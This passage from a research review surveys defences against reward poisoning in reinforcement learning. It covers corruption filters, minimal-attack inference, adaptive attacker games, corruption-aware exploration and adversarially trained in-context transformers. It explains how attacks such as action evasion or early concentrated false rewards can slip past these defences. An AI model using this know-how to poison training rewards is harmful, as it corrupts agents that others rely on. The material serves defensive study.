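Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $W$ limits the size of the weights and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The number $\kappa$ is small if the agent can start episodes from a good spread of the states that the best policy visits. FPG doesn't require $\varepsilon$ as an input, but it does require Q-values that are linear in known features, a small set of actions and a suitable spread of starting states.

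The formula describes how the loss grows with the corruption, but it gives little information about the loss on any particular task. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the terms in $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ alone come to about 3,160, although no policy can lose more than 100. Without the favourable starting states, the loss of Zhang and colleagues' exploring version grows as $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$ for $d$ features, and choosing its best settings requires knowing $\varepsilon$.

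Ordinary natural policy gradient also provably has some resistance if false rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Its loss grows as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, a better rate than the filter achieves against unlimited rewards. This supports combining range checks with natural policy gradient.

Zhang and colleagues added the filter to TRPO and trained it on six MuJoCo tasks, running each experiment three times. Under the scaled reward flipping that ruined ordinary TRPO, the filtered version did about as well as TRPO without an attack. On Humanoid, the filter removed more of the false data as the multiplier grew.

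### The weak-attack objection

Xu and colleagues object that reward flipping is too weak to test a defence, but they are referring to the plain sign flip, without the large multiplier that Zhang and colleagues used. The multiplier makes the attack more damaging to an ordinary learner, but it also makes the false data stand out, so the attack can still be easy to filter. Zhang and colleagues tuned the multiplier separately against FPG, but they tried no other kind of attack.

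Action evasion would be a harder test because FPG's guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$, the fraction of episodes that are corrupted, and a single false reward corrupts an episode. An attack on 1 per cent of steps, spread evenly over episodes of 1,000 steps, puts about ten false rewards in every episode, so $\varepsilon$ is 1. If the attacker concentrates the false rewards early in training instead, most episodes in the early batches may be corrupted, and SEVER works only while the corrupted share of a batch stays below a fixed limit.

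The other reason is that action evasion corrupts rewards consistently. In the two-action example, R earns −1 every time the agent tries it, so no reward for R looks unusual. A filter needs clean data for comparison, and the attacker has left none for R. Features that R shares with other actions could expose the inconsistency, and such shared features also make some targets intrinsically robust. Xu and colleagues didn't run action evasion against FPG, so their objection remains an argument about what the test left out.

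Another group of defences certifies that a policy will keep working if the attacker has altered no more than a certain amount of the training data. These certificates, such as those in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), are for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. An online agent collects its own data, so one false reward can change which states it visits next, and a cap on the number of altered records no longer limits the attack's effect.

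### Working backwards from a minimal attack

When an attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, the poisoned rewards still contain information about the true ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) use this information to limit the damage in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker knows the environment and wants the target policy to beat every other deterministic policy by a margin $\epsilon$. Among all reward tables that achieve this, the attacker picks the one closest to the true table in Euclidean distance. The agent sees only the poisoned table, but it knows the transitions and how the attacker chooses. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across all the true tables that could have led to the poisoned one.

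In the two-action example, suppose the attacker wants L to lead by 0.1. The smallest change lowers R from 1 to 0.55 and raises L from 0.2 to 0.65. The agent sees that L leads by exactly 0.1 and infers that the true rewards were $0.55+\alpha$ for R and $0.65-\alpha$ for L, for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. If it takes R with probability $q$, its true reward is

$$0.65 - 0.1q + \alpha(2q-1).$$

When $q$ is below one half, a large $\alpha$ can make this arbitrarily low. When $q$ is at least one half, the worst case is $\alpha = 0$, and the best choice of $q$ is exactly one half. The agent therefore tosses a coin and earns 0.6 on average. It would earn 0.2 if it trusted the false rewards and 1 if it knew the true ones.

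With several states, the agent can find the best defence by linear programming. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence's true score is never below its score under the false rewards. In their four-state example, the true scores are −0.42 for the target policy, 0.03 for the defence and 0.34 for the best policy.

The agent also has to guess the attacker's margin. If it sets its upper limit below the true margin, it concludes that no attack took place and adopts the target policy. If it sets the limit too high, it may abandon a policy that is actually best. For example, R leads L by 0.8 without an attack, so an agent that allows for margins up to 1 chooses between them with equal probability and earns 0.6 on average instead of 1.

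A black-box attacker who guesses a large penalty makes this trade-off worse. With a penalty of 2, the adaptive target attack changes the rewards to −1 for R and 0.2 for L, so L leads by 1.2. The agent must allow for margins of at least 1.2 to respond at all, and it then loses 0.4 in the unattacked task. The attack also never raises the target's reward, which violates the assumption of a minimal change. The coin toss happens to help here, but the reasoning behind it no longer applies.

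Whether a guarantee is possible also depends on the attacker's cost function. If that function could be anything, no policy has a guarantee. Some problems also allow no guarantee when the attacker minimises only the largest single change. Banihashem and colleagues' main experiments use two problems, one with nine states and two actions, and a grid with 18 states and four actions. The defence beat the target policy in both as long as the agent's limit was high enough. Random noise in the rewards after the attack reduced the benefit because it blurred the exact leads that identify a minimal attack. A deep learner would rarely see such exact leads because it only estimates Q-values.

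### When the attacker learns about the defence

An attacker who knows the agent's limit can set the margin just above it. If the agent allows for margins up to 0.2, the attacker makes L lead by 0.3 and the agent takes L every time. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) treat this as a repeated game in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*. Each round has a new reward function. The attacker chooses a margin and poisons the rewards, the defender chooses a defence setting, and both then adjust. The attacker has an unlimited budget and sees the defender's setting after every round.

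The defender's method, Exp3-DARP, picks a setting at random each round, favouring those with higher weights. It then observes the true score of the resulting policy and raises the weights of settings that do well. Its regret, the total score it loses compared with the best single setting, grows at most as $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$ for $T$ rounds and $D$ settings. With ten settings and 10,000 rounds, the loss is at most of the order of 0.05 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. A second algorithm does better if the true rewards vary at random instead of adversarially and the attacker changes strategy gradually.

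Nika and colleagues also show that weaker defences, which ignore the poisoned rewards and the structure of the attack, can lose a constant amount per round no matter how long the game lasts. In three synthetic environments, their methods clearly beat an agent with no defence, a fixed defence, and a simple learner that used only the feedback.

Low regret here means the defender chose its setting well, but even the best setting may leave the agent with a poor policy. The defender also needs the true score of its policy after every round, and obtaining that score amounts to a trusted audit. Each round covers a whole learning problem, so the method suits an owner who trains many agents better than one who trains a single robot.

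### Exploring with a margin for corruption

The fixed-penalty attacks work because the agent stops trying an action after a few bad rewards. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust learner should treat possible corruption as another source of uncertainty and keep trying an action until even the worst corruption couldn't make a good action look bad. An attacker who can change the rewards by at most $C$ in total can shift the average reward of an action tried $n$ times by at most $C/n$. The learner adds this margin to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest sum.

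Suppose the attacker in the two-action example has a total budget of 1,000 and spends it all on lowering R. After 500 false rewards, R averages −1, but its margin is 1,000/500 = 2, so the sum of its average and margin is still 1 and never falls below that. The sum for L is 0.2 plus 1,000 divided by the number of times the agent has tried L, which drops below 1 after 1,250 tries. The agent therefore takes L at most about 1,250 times in 10,000 steps and loses about 1,000 in true reward, as much as the attacker's budget. An undefended agent would take L at nearly every step.

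This protection requires a good estimate of $C$. If the agent allowed for a budget of 10,000, it could try L up to 12,500 times before settling on R, which is more tries than the whole run contains. The delay grows further with many states. Zhang and colleagues describe an early algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues that works without knowledge of $C$, which here is the number of corrupted episodes. Its regret grows as $C\sqrt T$ in finite problems and $C^2\sqrt T$ in linear ones. Over 10,000 episodes, these bounds become uninformative at about 100 corrupted episodes in finite problems and about 10 in linear ones.

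A neural network has no such simple margin, because training it on one false reward can change its predictions for many other states, and no general formula limits by how much. In a table, a false reward for one action directly changes one entry, so the learner can count how many true rewards would outweigh it. In a linear model, the learner can still measure how well its data cover an action's features.

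Theorists often express this difficulty through the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a learner who has seen a function's earlier values can still be surprised by the next one. It is 100 for a table with 100 entries and about ten for a linear function of ten features, because ten well-chosen values determine the rest. A flexible network can fit all the data so far and still take almost any value at the next point. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of small eluder dimensions only for linear functions and a close relative, generalised linear functions. Guarantees that depend on a small eluder dimension therefore don't cover neural networks in general.

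### Training in several environments

*Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) proposes training the agent in several environments with different transitions. The agent averages the Q-values from all of them and takes the action with the highest average. A separate check compares the variance of the rewards across environments with the variance expected without an attack, and raises an alarm if the ratio of the two exceeds a threshold.

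Bouhaddi and Adi assume a white-box attacker who limits the size and frequency of the changes and can't poison every reward in every environment. They refer to experimental results in their introduction, but the paper contains no experiments and they leave them to future work in the conclusion, so there is no task, budget or result by which to judge the defence. They returned to the problem in *When Rewards Deceive*, a paper on counteracting reward poisoning in online deep reinforcement learning.

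The variance check can't detect an attack that lowers average rewards equally in every environment. For example, if three environments have average rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, lowering the rewards in the first by 0.5 raises the variance about fourteenfold, but lowering them in all three by 0.5 leaves it unchanged. A fixed penalty rule depends only on the state and action, so an attacker can easily apply the same rule everywhere. Averaging the Q-values doesn't help if all of them contain the same penalty. To calculate the expected variance, the defender must also know what the true rewards should be, and could use that knowledge to check individual rewards directly.

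### Learning to learn under attack

Adversarial training exposes a learner to attacks in advance, and the survey by Wu and colleagues lists it among the main defences in deep reinforcement learning. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applies adversarial training to a transformer that learns new tasks without changing its weights. The transformer reads a record of past states, actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. An attacker who falsifies rewards in this record corrupts this learning.

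The method trains the transformer alongside 200 attackers, one for each task. The attackers learn to lower the transformer's true reward, and the transformer learns to predict the best action from the poisoned record. In the main tests, the attack poisons a random 40 per cent of steps. Training penalizes each attacker for exceeding a budget $B$ on the combined size of its changes across all actions, or across all state-action pairs, measured as Euclidean distance.

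One set of tests gives the agent 500 choices among five actions, with average rewards between 0 and 1 and an attack budget of $B = 3$. Using the whole budget on the best action would lower its average reward by 1.2, more than the entire range. Another test, Darkroom2, uses a five-by-five grid with two goals, worth 1 and 2 per step. There the attacker can change each reward by −1, 0 or 1, and $B = 10$. The table shows each learner's results without an attack and against an attacker trained specifically to defeat it.

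| Task and measure | Learner | No attack | Attack trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five actions, total regret (lower is better) | Adversarially trained transformer | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| | Same transformer without adversarial training | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| | Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| | Robust method that trims extreme rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| Darkroom2, reward per episode (higher is better) | Adversarially trained transformer | 267.4 | 242.2 |
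| | Same transformer without adversarial training | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| | Natural policy gradient | 241.7 | 228.9 |

With five actions, choosing at random would give a regret of about 167, so the attack removes much of Thompson sampling's usual benefit. Adversarial training prevents most of this damage. In Darkroom2, the adversarially trained transformer's advantage over natural policy gradient is within the margin of error, which fits Zhang and colleagues' theorem that natural policy gradient tolerates bounded false rewards. But natural policy gradient needed 100 episodes of practice on each task. Without an attack, adversarial training lowered the transformer's reward by about 13 per cent.

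The largest test used Miniworld, a three-dimensional task in which the agent sees small images and must find the right one of four coloured boxes. With $B = 5$ and an attacker trained against the robust transformer, the transformer earned 104.8 per episode and PPO earned 83.5, though their confidence intervals just overlap. Without an attack, the transformer earned 112.7 and PPO earned 123.5.

The protection depends on the kind of attack the transformer trained against. Sasnauskas and colleagues built an attacker that adapts to the agent's past behaviour. Against it, a transformer trained only on fixed attacks had a regret of 88.1 in the five-action task, hardly better than the standard methods. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1. The robust transformer did slightly worse than Thompson sampling against a simple random attack (regret of 38.7 versus 34.2).

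The attack corrupts rewards at random steps, so about 60 per cent of the rewards for every action remain true. The transformer learned in training which rewards are plausible, and may have learned to discount those that seem too low. Action evasion would leave no true rewards for the penalised action. The method also requires clean training environments and a source of optimal actions, so it can't protect an agent that must learn its only task from poisoned rewards.

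### Defences against the black-box penalty attacks

None of these experiments used action evasion, action inducing or the adaptive target attack. Zhang and colleagues used scaled reward flipping, both Banihashem and colleagues and Nika and colleagues used attacks that fit their own models, and Sasnauskas and colleagues used attackers they trained themselves. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ran the adaptive target attack on representations their test classed as robust, but only as a baseline, and they did not add a defence to the learner.

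A shared benchmark could make such tests easier. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, in which a "disruptor" can alter the agent's observations, rewards or actions. The disruptor can add random noise or use an adversarial algorithm, such as a language model, to choose the disturbance. Gu and colleagues found that current algorithms often fell short on the harder tasks even when only one part of the process was disturbed. However, their formal definition of the reward disruptor receives only the reward as input. Action evasion also requires the state and the action, so researchers would have to extend the definition to include it.

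The only resistance to action evasion measured so far comes from ordinary learners. SAC in Hopper, for example, resisted the attack when the attacker altered 1 per cent of the rewards, but no longer did at 2 per cent.
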